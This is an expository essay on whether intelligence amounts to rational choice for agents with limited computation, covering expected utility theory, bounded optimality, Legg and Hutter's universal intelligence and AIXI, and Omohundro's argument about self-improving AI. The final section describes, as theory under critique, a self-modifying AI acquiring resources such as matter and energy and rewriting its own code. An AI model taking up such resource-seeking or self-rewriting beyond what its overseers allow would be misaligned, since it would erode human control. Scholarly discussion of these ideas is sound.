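# Whether Intelligence Can Be Identified with Rational Choice under Bounded Computation

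## The question and the notions it rests on

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure what they will lead to. Its ideal is the perfectly rational agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability the agent assigns to that outcome. Economists built much of their theory on this ideal, and some artificial intelligence researchers have also treated it as an account of intelligence. But finding the best action takes computation, which takes time, and every real agent has limited time. Researchers disagree about whether intelligence is still a matter of rational choice given that limit, and if so, what "rational" should then mean.

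Chess is a finite game, so a program can in principle follow every line of play to its end, work back from the final positions and choose a move that no opponent could exploit. Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that such a program will choose the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. In a tournament, it would run out of time before making its first move and lose even to a beginner. Whether we call the program intelligent depends on whether we judge it by the move it would eventually choose or by its failure to move in the time allowed.

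### Expected utility and the theorem behind it

Suppose a player has two possible moves. By her estimate, a quiet move gives her a 20 per cent chance of winning, a 70 per cent chance of a draw and a 10 per cent chance of losing, while a sacrifice gives her a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent chance of losing. If a win is worth 1 to her, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, the quiet move has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.55. The sacrifice has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so she should play the quiet move. Now suppose it is the last round, she needs a win to take first prize, and she cares about nothing else. A draw is then worth 0 to her, so the expected utility of the quiet move falls to 0.2 while that of the sacrifice stays at 0.5, and she should sacrifice.

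Her probabilities are the same in both cases, but the worth of a draw to her has changed. Utility measures that worth, taking into account everything she cares about. In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, a survey of what economic ideas of rationality could do for AI, Doyle (1992) warns against confusing utility with any single ingredient of it, such as money or running time. An hour of computing reduces utility by an amount that depends on what the answer was for and when the agent needed it.

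The numbers may look arbitrary, and the standard reply is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It starts from preferences and derives the utilities. The agent compares prospects, which are lists of outcomes with a known probability attached to each, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the conditions on these comparisons as three axioms:

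- Ordering: of any two prospects the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, and if it likes P at least as well as Q, and Q at least as well as R, then it likes P at least as well as R.
- The Archimedean axiom: if the agent ranks P above Q and Q above R, then some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to it as Q.
- Independence: if the agent likes P at least as well as Q, it keeps that order when someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect R.

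If an agent's preferences satisfy all three, there is a utility function u such that the agent likes P at least as well as Q exactly when V(P) ≥ V(Q), where V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ) is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The Archimedean axiom gives the utilities meaning. If a win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0, an agent that values a draw at 0.5 is indifferent between agreeing a draw and tossing a fair coin for the game. The zero point and the unit are conventions because, as Doyle notes, multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change any of the agent's choices.

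The theorem is conditional on the axioms and does not show that an agent must accept them. Some decision theorists drop one or another, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the demand that an agent be able to rank every pair of prospects is more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality. For the chess program, it matters more that the axioms constrain the pattern of an agent's preferences but not the work of arriving at them. An agent that satisfies them chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, whether it calculates, follows a habit or gets lucky. Doyle compares the lucky case to a stopped clock, which is right twice a day. A rule that always gives the same answer makes a rational choice whenever that answer happens to be best. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion may also choose rationally, with very little thought.

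This omission was part of the axioms' appeal to economists. The axioms, together with Paul Samuelson's account of utility as revealed by choices, shifted economic modelling from how people reason to what they choose. Economists could then leave the procedure behind a choice to other fields. A designer of chess programs cannot, because the procedure is the only thing a designer can write.

### Agent function, agent program and machine

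To state the problem exactly, Russell and Subramanian separate three things that are often confused under the word "agent". The first is the agent function, a mapping from everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action, however the agent produces that action. For chess, this function can be pictured as an enormous table. Each row pairs a possible history of positions, opponent's moves and clock readings with what the agent does at that instant. Very often, the agent does not make a move yet.

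The agent program is code that runs on a machine and has an internal state, which holds what it has computed so far. At each tick, the machine takes the program, its internal state and the latest percept (what the agent perceives at that moment), executes a finite number of instructions, and returns an updated internal state and an action. If the program has not reached a decision by the end of the tick, the action is null. The program and machine together therefore determine the agent function, including when the agent does nothing. Running the same program on a machine twice as fast changes the agent function because the agent acts sooner.

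For a given set of opponents and a given scoring rule, the best agent function is the one that scores the most points on average. This definition does not refer to any machine. The exhaustive chess program picks an unbeatable move in every position, but it produces a much worse agent function because it ignores an important percept, the fall of its own flag when its time runs out. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible for a machine if some program on that machine produces it. They claim that the best agent function for tournament chess is not feasible on an ordinary personal computer.

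Which agent function is "best" depends on whose utilities are used. In their framework, the utility function is the designer's and lies outside the agent. It scores the history of the world that results from the agent's behaviour, and the program need not represent it. Doyle adds that an artificial agent can have its own preferences, which may differ from those of its designer or user by mistake, on purpose, or because experience has changed them. A program can therefore be rational given its own preferences and still fail by its designer's standards.

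### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian list four properties that a theory of artificial intelligence might target. All four involve doing the best thing, but they differ in the set of options from which the best is chosen.

*Perfect rationality* means taking the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, with no time allowed for finding it. A perfectly rational chess program would have its move ready as soon as its opponent moved. No program does this except in trivial games.

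An agent has *calculative rationality* if it eventually returns the action that was best when it began deliberating. The exhaustive chess program has this property, but it loses every game because it runs out of time.

*Metalevel rationality*, also called Type II rationality, means choosing the best combination of deliberation and action for each decision, taking into account the time and computation that deliberation uses. On each turn, a chess program with this property would explore the lines of play that lead it to the best move it could reach within the time limit.

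*Bounded optimality* means running the program with the highest expected utility of all those the machine can run. The bounded-optimal chess program for a particular computer would score the most points under tournament conditions, even if it played many second-rate moves.

Metalevel rationality is an obvious repair to try, but it requires a program to decide which lines of play are worth exploring. That decision is itself a computation, often a harder one than choosing the move. A program that used all its time working out the best way to use that time would also lose on time. Practical chess programs avoid this by using rough rules about how far ahead to look, but these rules depart from metalevel rationality and are hard to justify if one considers each decision by itself.

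Bounded optimality avoids this problem because it applies the choice to whole programs instead of single turns. A rough rule is justified if the program that contains it does better, over all the games it will play, than any rival program on the same machine. A best program must exist because a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. For a computer with eight megabytes, the number of candidates is two to the power of about 67 million. Far fewer of them play legal chess, and at least one of those must have the best expected score. Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot say which. In the interview *Defining Intelligence*, Russell describes the idea as the best possible program for a machine that "can only do a certain amount of computation before the world changes."

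### Degrees of difficulty

"Too hard to compute" can mean several things, which terms from computer science distinguish. A function is *computable* if some program, given any input, eventually stops and returns the right output, however long that takes. The best move in chess is computable in this sense, so the exhaustive program makes sense in principle, but it is little help to anyone with limited time. An agent function is *feasible* if a particular machine can produce its outputs at the right moments, so the feasible agent functions are a small part of the computable ones.

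A function is *limit computable* if a program can give a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, though one may never know when it has settled. The usual example is whether a given program will ever halt. No program can answer this correctly in every case, but one can start with the guess "no", run the given program, and change the guess to "yes" if it halts. The guess changes at most once and ends up correct, but while it is still "no", an observer cannot tell whether it is final or the program needs more time. Every computable function is limit computable, but the reverse does not hold.

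The third term, *NP-hard*, describes problems that are usually computable but can take a lot of computation. Computer scientists count a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. A familiar example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 possible tours, and twenty allow about 6 × 10^16. Some methods are better than trying every tour, but nobody has found a fast one for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. NP-hardness concerns how running time grows in the worst cases as problems get larger, so typical cases may still be easy, and a nearly optimal answer may be quick to find. The term does not strictly apply to chess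 on the ordinary board, because the board's size is fixed.

### How the question arose

Herbert Simon, an economist and later one of the founders of artificial intelligence, objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) to the "economic man" of the textbooks, who knows his circumstances thoroughly, has stable and complete preferences, and can calculate which course of action will best satisfy them. Such a chooser must attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all outcomes consistently, and know either what each action will lead to or how probable each result is, so that nothing unanticipated can happen. Simon found no evidence that people perform these computations, or could perform them, when they face choices of any complexity. McSweeney's *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* traces the paper to a 1953 study for the RAND Corporation and notes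 that Simon's phrase "bounded rationality" does not appear in the 1955 paper; he first used it in print in 1957.

Simon proposed that limits on computing power belong among the constraints that define a rational choice, alongside the available options and the value of their outcomes. He did not conclude that people are irrational. He wrote that part of what a theorist calls "the environment" may lie inside the organism's own skin. Russell and Subramanian's framework likewise treats the machine as one of these constraints. In Simon's own positive theory, which differs from theirs, the chooser stops at an option that is good enough.

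Artificial intelligence began with a different ideal, drawn from logic. In 1958, John McCarthy proposed that an agent should take any action that it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. He thought that a young field should first achieve capability in principle and turn to practice later. According to Russell and Subramanian, this led to a tradition of designing calculatively rational programs and then trying to speed them up. They doubt that researchers would have taken this approach if they had known about the later intractability results.

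In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary, or Type I, rationality from what he called Type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". He also offered a fairly simple procedure for applying Type II rationality to chess. AI researchers were discussing the idea of bounded optimality by the mid-1980s, and Eric Horvitz used the term in 1987.

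Russell and Subramanian credit Jon Doyle with identifying intelligence outright with rationality. By their account, he proposed in 1983 that AI be defined as the computational study of rational behaviour. This attribution is doubtful. In *What is Rational Psychology?*, Doyle (1983) argues for a mathematical study of all possible minds, among which he counts vending machines, and states that this is "not the study of rational agents". Russell and Subramanian cite a magazine article shortened from a full report, and the definition does not appear in that report. In 1992 Doyle did make the weaker proposal that economic rationality deserves as large a place in AI as logic. Still, the idea of defining the field by rational behaviour was certainly in circulation by 1995.

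### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement "intelligence is rationality" can express a definition, a description or a standard, and different evidence bears on each.

Taken as a definition, the claim means that being intelligent is the same thing as choosing rationally, and one can test it against cases. The exhaustive chess program is a counterexample to calculative rationality if an intelligent player must be able to move in time. Doyle's stopped clock is a problem for any definition based on single choices, because a fixed rule can pick the best action by accident. A defender can answer that intelligence shows across many situations, and Russell and Subramanian build this in by scoring an agent on its average result over a set of environments. This deals with accidental success, but it makes the definition depend on which environments someone has chosen.

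As a description, the statement means that the people, animals and programs we already consider intelligent choose as the theory predicts, and observation settles whether they do. Simon's remark about the missing evidence is an objection to the description but not, by itself, to the definition, since someone who accepts the definition can reply that people are less intelligent than they suppose.

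As a standard, it means that designers should build systems to be rational, or that we should judge systems by how close they come. These uses differ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with arithmetic. Peano's axioms determine which sums are correct, but nobody would teach them to a child to improve her adding, because good teaching also depends on what the pupil can do. Similarly, perfect play in chess is a good measure of how bad a move was, but telling a program with two hours on its clock to compute it is useless. The fact that no machine can be perfectly rational is therefore a strong objection to perfect rationality as a design goal, but hardly an objection to using it as a measure.

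Russell and Subramanian make three separate claims about bounded optimality. They think few will dispute that it is a desirable property for a system to have. They set out to show, for simple machines and tasks, that one can construct programs that provably have it. They are least committed to the claim that artificial intelligence as a whole is usefully described as the study of bounded optimality, and they allow that this description may not last.

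## Intelligence defined without regard to computing cost

Bounded optimality judges a program by what its machine makes possible. The opposite approach is to work out how an ideal agent would behave with unlimited computation, and to measure real agents against that. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argues that a theory of intelligence would still have something to explain under this assumption. Unlimited computation would let a chess program search every line to the end, but chess is a special case because its rules are fixed and a search can begin at once. It would not by itself produce a program that can drive a car or survive in the wild, because nobody has stated those problems exactly enough for a search to start. A driver has to learn how the world works while acting in it. On this view, a theory should first settle what the best behaviour is under that kind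 of ignorance, and only then ask how to compute it efficiently.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) give a more general reason to define a concept without regard to what anyone can compute. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every kind. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept cleanly and accept that practical tests will only approximate it.

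### The definition and its formula

After reviewing definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, Legg and Hutter propose their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make this exact, they need a way to give a goal to any agent, including one without language, so they use rewards, as animal trainers do. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

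The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history. It is an agent function that may also choose at random.
- μ is an environment, which gives the probability of each percept after any history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a program can compute and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
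- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. The program runs on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can imitate any other and that someone has to choose in advance.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each additional bit.

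Suppose there are two environments, each with a left and a right button. In the steady environment, pressing left earns 1/2 on the first press, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, while pressing right earns nothing. In the alternating environment, which resembles one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the first press earns nothing. Later presses can earn 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but only if the agent switches buttons each time. An agent can earn at most 1 in either environment. If the shortest programs for the steady and alternating environments are 3 and 5 bits long, the environments' weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

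| Policy | Reward in steady environment (weight 1/8) | Reward in alternating environment (weight 1/32) | Contribution to Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Switch every time, starting with left | 2/3 | 1 | 0.115 |

The switching policy collects more reward in total, but the other policy scores higher because it does better in the simpler environment. Neither learns. A policy that presses left first, stays with left if that earns a reward and otherwise switches every time would collect 1 in each environment. It would score 1/8 + 1/32 = 0.156, the most these two environments can contribute. The full measure adds infinitely many other environments, so specialists do badly. Legg and Hutter expect IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to score below a simple program that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation, because Deep Blue can only play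 chess.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter measure expected success over many environments, not the outcome in any one, because an intelligent choice can turn out badly. In their example, a stranger hands over a ten-dollar note each time the player says "yes", but shoots him if he says it in the thirteenth round. Saying "yes" in that round is still the intelligent choice given what the player knows.

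### How AIXI chooses

Hutter's ideal agent AIXI works like the learning policy above, but treats every computable environment as a possibility. It begins with a mixture of them all:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(percepts | actions)

The mixture ξ gives a weight to any series of percepts that might follow a series of actions. After each percept, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to update the weight of each environment in the mixture. Environments gain weight if they made the percept likely and disappear if they ruled it out. AIXI then considers each action it could take, each percept that might follow, each action it could take after that, and so on to the end of its planning period. Working back from the end, it averages over the percepts and picks the best action at each step. It takes the first action of the best plan and repeats the calculation after the next percept.

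With only the two toy environments, the weights 1/8 and 1/32 amount to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the agent presses left, it learns at once which environment it is in from whether it gets a reward, and it goes on to collect 1 in either case. If it presses right, it forgoes 1/2 in the steady environment and nothing in the alternating one, so it can expect 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. It therefore presses left. AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. It experiments when it expects the information to add more reward than the experiment gives up.

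AIXI maximises universal intelligence because Υ(π) is the reward that policy π can expect in the mixture ξ. The two are equal because averaging over environments and adding up rewards can be done in either order. AIXI is by definition a policy with the highest expected reward in ξ, so it also has the highest Υ, provided that both use the same reference machine. This result is not independent evidence for the measure, since Legg and Hutter derived the measure from a ranking of agents that was built to reflect AIXI's equations.

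AIXI also maximizes reward only on average. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which both men helped write, other agents can earn more than AIXI in some environments, but none has a higher expected reward under these weights. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that passengers in a self-driving car would be better off with Google's system, which starts with knowledge of our world, though AIXI would do better at tasks unrelated to driving.

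The construction does not require rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces them with a utility function over whole histories, and a best policy still exists if events far enough in the future make little difference to utility. AIXI is therefore perfect rationality with prescribed starting beliefs. No program can compute it, although Hutter also designed a time-bounded version.

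### "Either superfluous, or wrong"

Some definitions of intelligence, including Ray Kurzweil's and Pei Wang's, mention limited resources. Legg and Hutter consider this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computing are unavoidable, they already constrain every agent, so a definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, someone might discover a far more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

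The first half of the argument works only if the cost of computing affects the score. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits as long as the agent needs. The exhaustive chess program therefore gets a perfect score at chess, however long it takes to move. Legg and Hutter say that taking turns is not a serious restriction, and one can repair the framework by letting the environment keep running while the program computes, as Russell and Subramanian do. The chess program then loses on time and its score falls, even though the definition does not mention resources. Mentioning resources in the definition is therefore unnecessary for scoring an existing agent, but it still matters for judging how well a designer has done, because the top of the scale is AIXI's score, which no machine can reach.

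In support of the second half, Legg and Hutter imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human. We would not call the rat more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. This is a good argument against dividing performance by resources, a ratio they call efficiency and treat as important but separate. It also counts against equating intelligence with making the best use of whatever one has, since an ordinary rat might use its brain better than a person does. But the example is a weaker argument against comparing performance under the same resource limit. If two students answer every exam question correctly, one in twenty minutes and the other in three hours, most people would call the faster one cleverer. Legg and Hutter could reply that the faster student will also do better at urgent tasks, which count towards the total, but this is true only if the environments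 do not wait for the agent to respond.

Legg and Hutter's measure is also in tension with what they say about learning. They remark that solving a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, since an agent could simply try a vast number of solutions. Their measure penalises an agent that tries these solutions in the world, but not one that tries them internally between actions. A defender can answer that the second agent needs an accurate model of the world to try the solutions on, and that acquiring this model is what takes intelligence. This is plausible for driving but not for chess, where the rules supply the model.

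### The lookup table

If only performance matters, it makes no difference how an agent achieves it. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table, and argued that it would have no real intelligence however well it talked. Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. In their view, any agent that succeeds in a huge range of environments has the ability they set out to define.

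*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this case applies directly to the measure. In the paper's version of the measure, later rewards count for less, so a table that stores only AIXI's first moves can come as close to the maximum score as one likes if it stores enough of them. If each reward counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before, 90 moves are enough to come within 0.01 of the maximum on a scale from 0 to 1. With two possible percepts per cycle, that table would need about 10^27 rows.

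We ordinarily judge intelligence partly by results and partly by how they are produced. We judge a chess player by her results, and would do so even if we learned something odd about her brain, but we also distinguish between working out an answer and copying it. Legg and Hutter make a related distinction when they attribute solving a problem immediately to experience, and learning quickly to intelligence. This does not exclude the lookup table, which has a row for every possible history and would therefore behave exactly like a fast learner for 90 moves in an unfamiliar environment.

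The objection that such a table would never fit into any real memory relies on the kind of limit that the definition leaves out. Requiring an agent to represent its subject in compressed form, as David Dowe proposed for the Turing test, adds a criterion other than performance. A defender of the measure therefore has to accept that the table is intelligent. This position is consistent, and an engineer who only wants a machine that works may not mind it, but many people mean something else by "intelligent".

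### The choice of reference machine

A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine. The usual defence is that any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of that program to any complexity. An agent that uses these weights to predict a computable series of digits makes a limited number of errors, and changing the machine raises that limit only by a constant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the theorems that researchers prove in this field always hold for every universal machine.

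Rankings of agents are less stable. If another reference machine needed 5 bits for the steady toy environment and 3 for the alternating one, the policy of always pressing left would score 0.031 and the switching policy 0.146, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem in 2007 but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. The learning policy fits that expectation, since it collects all the reward under either set of weights.

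Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI itself has no such protection. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, one can construct an environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Giving this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplying the ordinary mixture by ε/2, for a small ε, still produces a mixture of all computable environments, but with what they call a *dogmatic prior*.

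An AIXI with these starting beliefs does not discover its mistake by following the policy, because both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts until the first departure, so neither gains weight. It expects to earn at most ε/(1 + ε) by departing, which is less than ε, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. In one example, the policy predicts only every third digit correctly, and AIXI does worse than someone guessing at random. An agent that only predicts avoids this trap because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted, whereas an agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions.

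An AIXI built for one machine can therefore score close to the minimum when another machine defines the measure. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum for some choice of machine. In 2003, Hutter described AIXI as free of parameters and said there were strong arguments that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In 2015, he and Leike called it a relative theory, meaning that it depends on the choice of machine.

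Leike and Hutter accept the objection that these reference machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily machines imitate each other, but the probability distribution he sought does not exist. One could require short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. A bad machine can also be close to the ordinary one, since with ε at 0.01 it needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers the partial answer that any class of machines with desirable properties for induction must exclude arbitrary weightings.

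One can also change the agent. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp explores more than AIXI, and its average shortfall from the best it could still achieve approaches zero for any reference machine. But it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and the measure of intelligence still depends just as much on the reference machine. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. The right data would help, since a single unpunished departure rules out the punishing environment, but one can construct another environment that punishes only later departures.

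In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) sees the result as a sign of a deeper mistake. Software does nothing until something interprets it, so he writes performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the program, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the world. Any claim about f₁'s performance is then subjective, because it depends on f₂. He compares the idea of an intelligent program to Descartes's separation of mind and body.

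This is a fair objection to calling a program intelligent regardless of what runs it, but it applies less clearly to universal intelligence, which measures behaviour after any interpreter has run. The reference machine assigns starting beliefs and need not be the computer that runs the agent. Bennett's alternative is also partly relative. He treats all tasks as equally likely and recommends the least specific policy that fits the examples, but this gives an upper bound on intelligence only within a fixed "abstraction layer", usually a finite vocabulary for describing the world.

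### Whether simpler worlds are more likely

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) question the weights. As economists who study decisions with missing data, they welcome a definition of intelligence based on decisions, but they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Nature contains both simple and complex things, and people disagree about what "simple" means. They note that learning theory can justify preferring simple hypotheses as a way to predict well, without assuming that the truth is simple. They also object to choosing a single hypothesis when several fit the evidence.

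The last objection does not apply to AIXI, which keeps every hypothesis that fits. The charge of vagueness does not apply either once someone has chosen a reference machine, though that choice is disputed. The main objection also has a mathematical reply. The weights of infinitely many environments must have a finite total, and only finitely many environments have programs of any given length, so the weights must approach zero as the programs get longer. Some preference for simplicity is therefore unavoidable in the long run. But this does not justify halving the weight for each additional bit, and it does not restrict how one weights the first trillion environments.

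The weights matter so much because the less controversial parts of decision theory don't help here. Dominitz and Manski explain that nearly everyone agrees on rejecting dominated actions, those for which some alternative is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one, but that there is no single best way to choose among the rest. Leike and Hutter proved that no policy is dominated if the possible states are all the computable environments. For any policy and any rival that does better somewhere, there is an environment that leads both to a point where they differ, then forever rewards the first policy for its choice and punishes the rival for its own. Whether one policy counts as more intelligent than another therefore always depends on the weights.

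## The rational agent that rewrites itself

AIXI is perfectly rational from its first action because Hutter defined it that way. Any program that people build will start with faults. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company Self-Aware Systems worked on self-improving software, argued in 2007 that a capable system that can change its own code has reason to remove such faults. In his view, it will move towards maximising expected utility whatever its original design. If he is right, intelligent systems will end up choosing rationally, even if nobody defines intelligence as rational choice.

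### Omohundro's argument

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro claims that self-improving systems converge on the architecture of von Neumann's expected utility maximiser. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Everything an agent does uses resources, which Omohundro lists as space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). Having more of them helps with almost any goal.
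2. If an agent's preferences or beliefs break the axioms of expected utility theory, there are situations in which it gives up resources and gets nothing it values in return.
3. An agent that understands its own code can find these weaknesses and remove them, and its goals give it a reason to do so.
4. An agent with no such weaknesses left acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

A system that evolved in some complicated way may not obey any particular set of axioms. Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) therefore describes violations of the axioms as *vulnerabilities*, or ways of using up resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards.

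The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. The philosopher Adam Bales gives an example in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). An agent has an apple. It prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each of these exchanges. A trader sells it a banana for the apple and a penny, then a carrot for the banana and a penny, then an apple for the carrot and a penny. The agent has an apple again and is three pence poorer. If it started with £10, it would have one penny left after 333 rounds. Decision theorists call this a *money pump*.

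No utility function over fruit and money can describe this agent. If a, b and c are the values of the three fruits in pence, its trades require b > a + 1, c > b + 1 and a > c + 1. Together these give a > a + 3, which is impossible.

The pump works on an agent that considers each offer on its own. Suppose instead that the agent foresees all three offers and knows that the trader will leave if it refuses one. It can predict that if it bought the carrot, it would then buy the apple, which it likes less than the banana. So it buys the banana and refuses the carrot. Philosophers have devised more elaborate pumps meant to work on agents with foresight, and Bales accepts that such arguments exist for circular preferences.

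Inconsistent beliefs cost money too. Suppose an agent gives each of the two horses in a race a 60 per cent chance of winning. It will pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the first horse wins, and another 60 pence for a similar ticket on the second. It has then spent £1.20 to receive £1, whichever horse wins. Omohundro considers such cases more important than circular preferences because most real decisions involve uncertainty.

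Evolution also removes such faults, but only those that matter in situations animals meet. Omohundro describes a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew into the bumper for hours every day for a month. If shiny bumpers had been common where its ancestors lived, birds that ignored them would have had more offspring. Omohundro thinks a self-improving system will be more thorough, because it can look for weaknesses that no rival has exploited yet.

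### The cost of repair

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro adds that a system has an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". His slides *Minds Making Minds* (Self-Aware Systems, 2011) state that choosing a fully rational action takes on the order of N·Sᴺ·Aᴺ computing steps, where N is the number of time steps, S the number of possible percepts and A the number of possible actions. With ten of each, that is about 10^21 steps. *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (Self-Aware Systems, 2011), another set of slides, acknowledges that full rationality takes too many resources and that real systems are irrational, "but not arbitrarily irrational".

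Omohundro's answer is that an agent should allocate computation as carefully as any other resource. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he explains this with two programs that share a fixed amount of memory. Suppose that with m megabytes, one takes 100/m seconds and the other takes 400/m seconds, and that 30 megabytes are available in total. An even split gives a total of about 33.3 seconds. Giving 10 megabytes to the first and 20 to the second reduces the total to 30 seconds. At that point, a little extra memory would save the same amount of time in either program. If it saved more time in one, moving memory to that program would reduce the total. Omohundro applies the same rule to the time an agent spends on learning, proving theorems and planning.

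As with metalevel rationality, each decision about computing also requires computation. Omohundro replies that this regress "bottoms out", because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further. That is true, but an agent can know that such a point exists without knowing where it is, and finding it may take a lot of computation.

An agent that repairs a fault only when the benefit justifies the computation required will keep some faults permanently. Which faults it keeps will depend on its machine and the situations it expects to meet, so the end point looks more like bounded optimality than perfect rationality. The agent may not reach even bounded optimality, because a series of small improvements can end at a program that no further small change would improve, even though a complete redesign would perform better.

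### Whether avoiding exploitation requires maximising

Bales examines a version of the argument in which the pressure towards consistency comes from developers, competition between systems, and AI tools that help to build better systems. He leaves self-modification aside because he finds it unclear whether systems would rewrite themselves to avoid exploitation. He rejects all three claims on which this version rests: that breaking any of the axioms leaves an agent open to exploitation, that advanced systems will not be exploitable, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

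The first claim fails for the Archimedean axiom, which Bales calls continuity. Suppose an agent prefers £10 to £5 and £5 to a catastrophe, but would take the £5 over any gamble between £10 and the catastrophe, however small the risk. No utility function with ordinary numbers fits these preferences, because it would make a small enough risk worth taking for the extra £5. The agent will give up a gamble that almost certainly pays £10 but carries a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe in exchange for a certain £9.99, and it would do the same if the risk were one in a trillion. This may be unwise, but it is not a guaranteed loss, because the agent pays the penny to remove a risk it cares about. Bales knows of no argument that such preferences lead to a guaranteed loss. An agent can therefore be safe from money pumps without acting as an expected utility maximiser.

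By itself, this weakens Omohundro's conclusion only slightly. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have had models of agents that violate only this axiom. Such an agent has several utilities in order of priority and consults a lower one only to break ties, which is still a kind of maximisation. Bales suggests using these models, or keeping the axiom as a simplifying assumption, though he warns that models with fewer axioms may be less useful for predicting what an agent will do.

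His case against the second claim is more fundamental because it concerns the incentive to repair. Many company boards decide by majority vote, even though they operate in highly competitive markets. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. The board's preferences are therefore circular, so in principle someone could drain its money through a cycle of trades. Companies still keep the voting rule, presumably because the danger is slight in practice or the rule has other advantages.

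Bales argues that the same may hold for an AI system. A weakness does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and can supply the goods. A determined opponent could also use fraud, threats or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. Consistency also takes computation that could have gone into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market better.

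An agent may also have reason to reject the repair, given its present preferences. Suppose the agent in the fruit example builds a successor that prefers carrots to bananas, bananas to apples and therefore carrots to apples. The successor is safe from the money pump, but it will pay a penny to exchange an apple for a carrot. The original agent prefers apples to carrots, so it would see the successor as paying for something worse.

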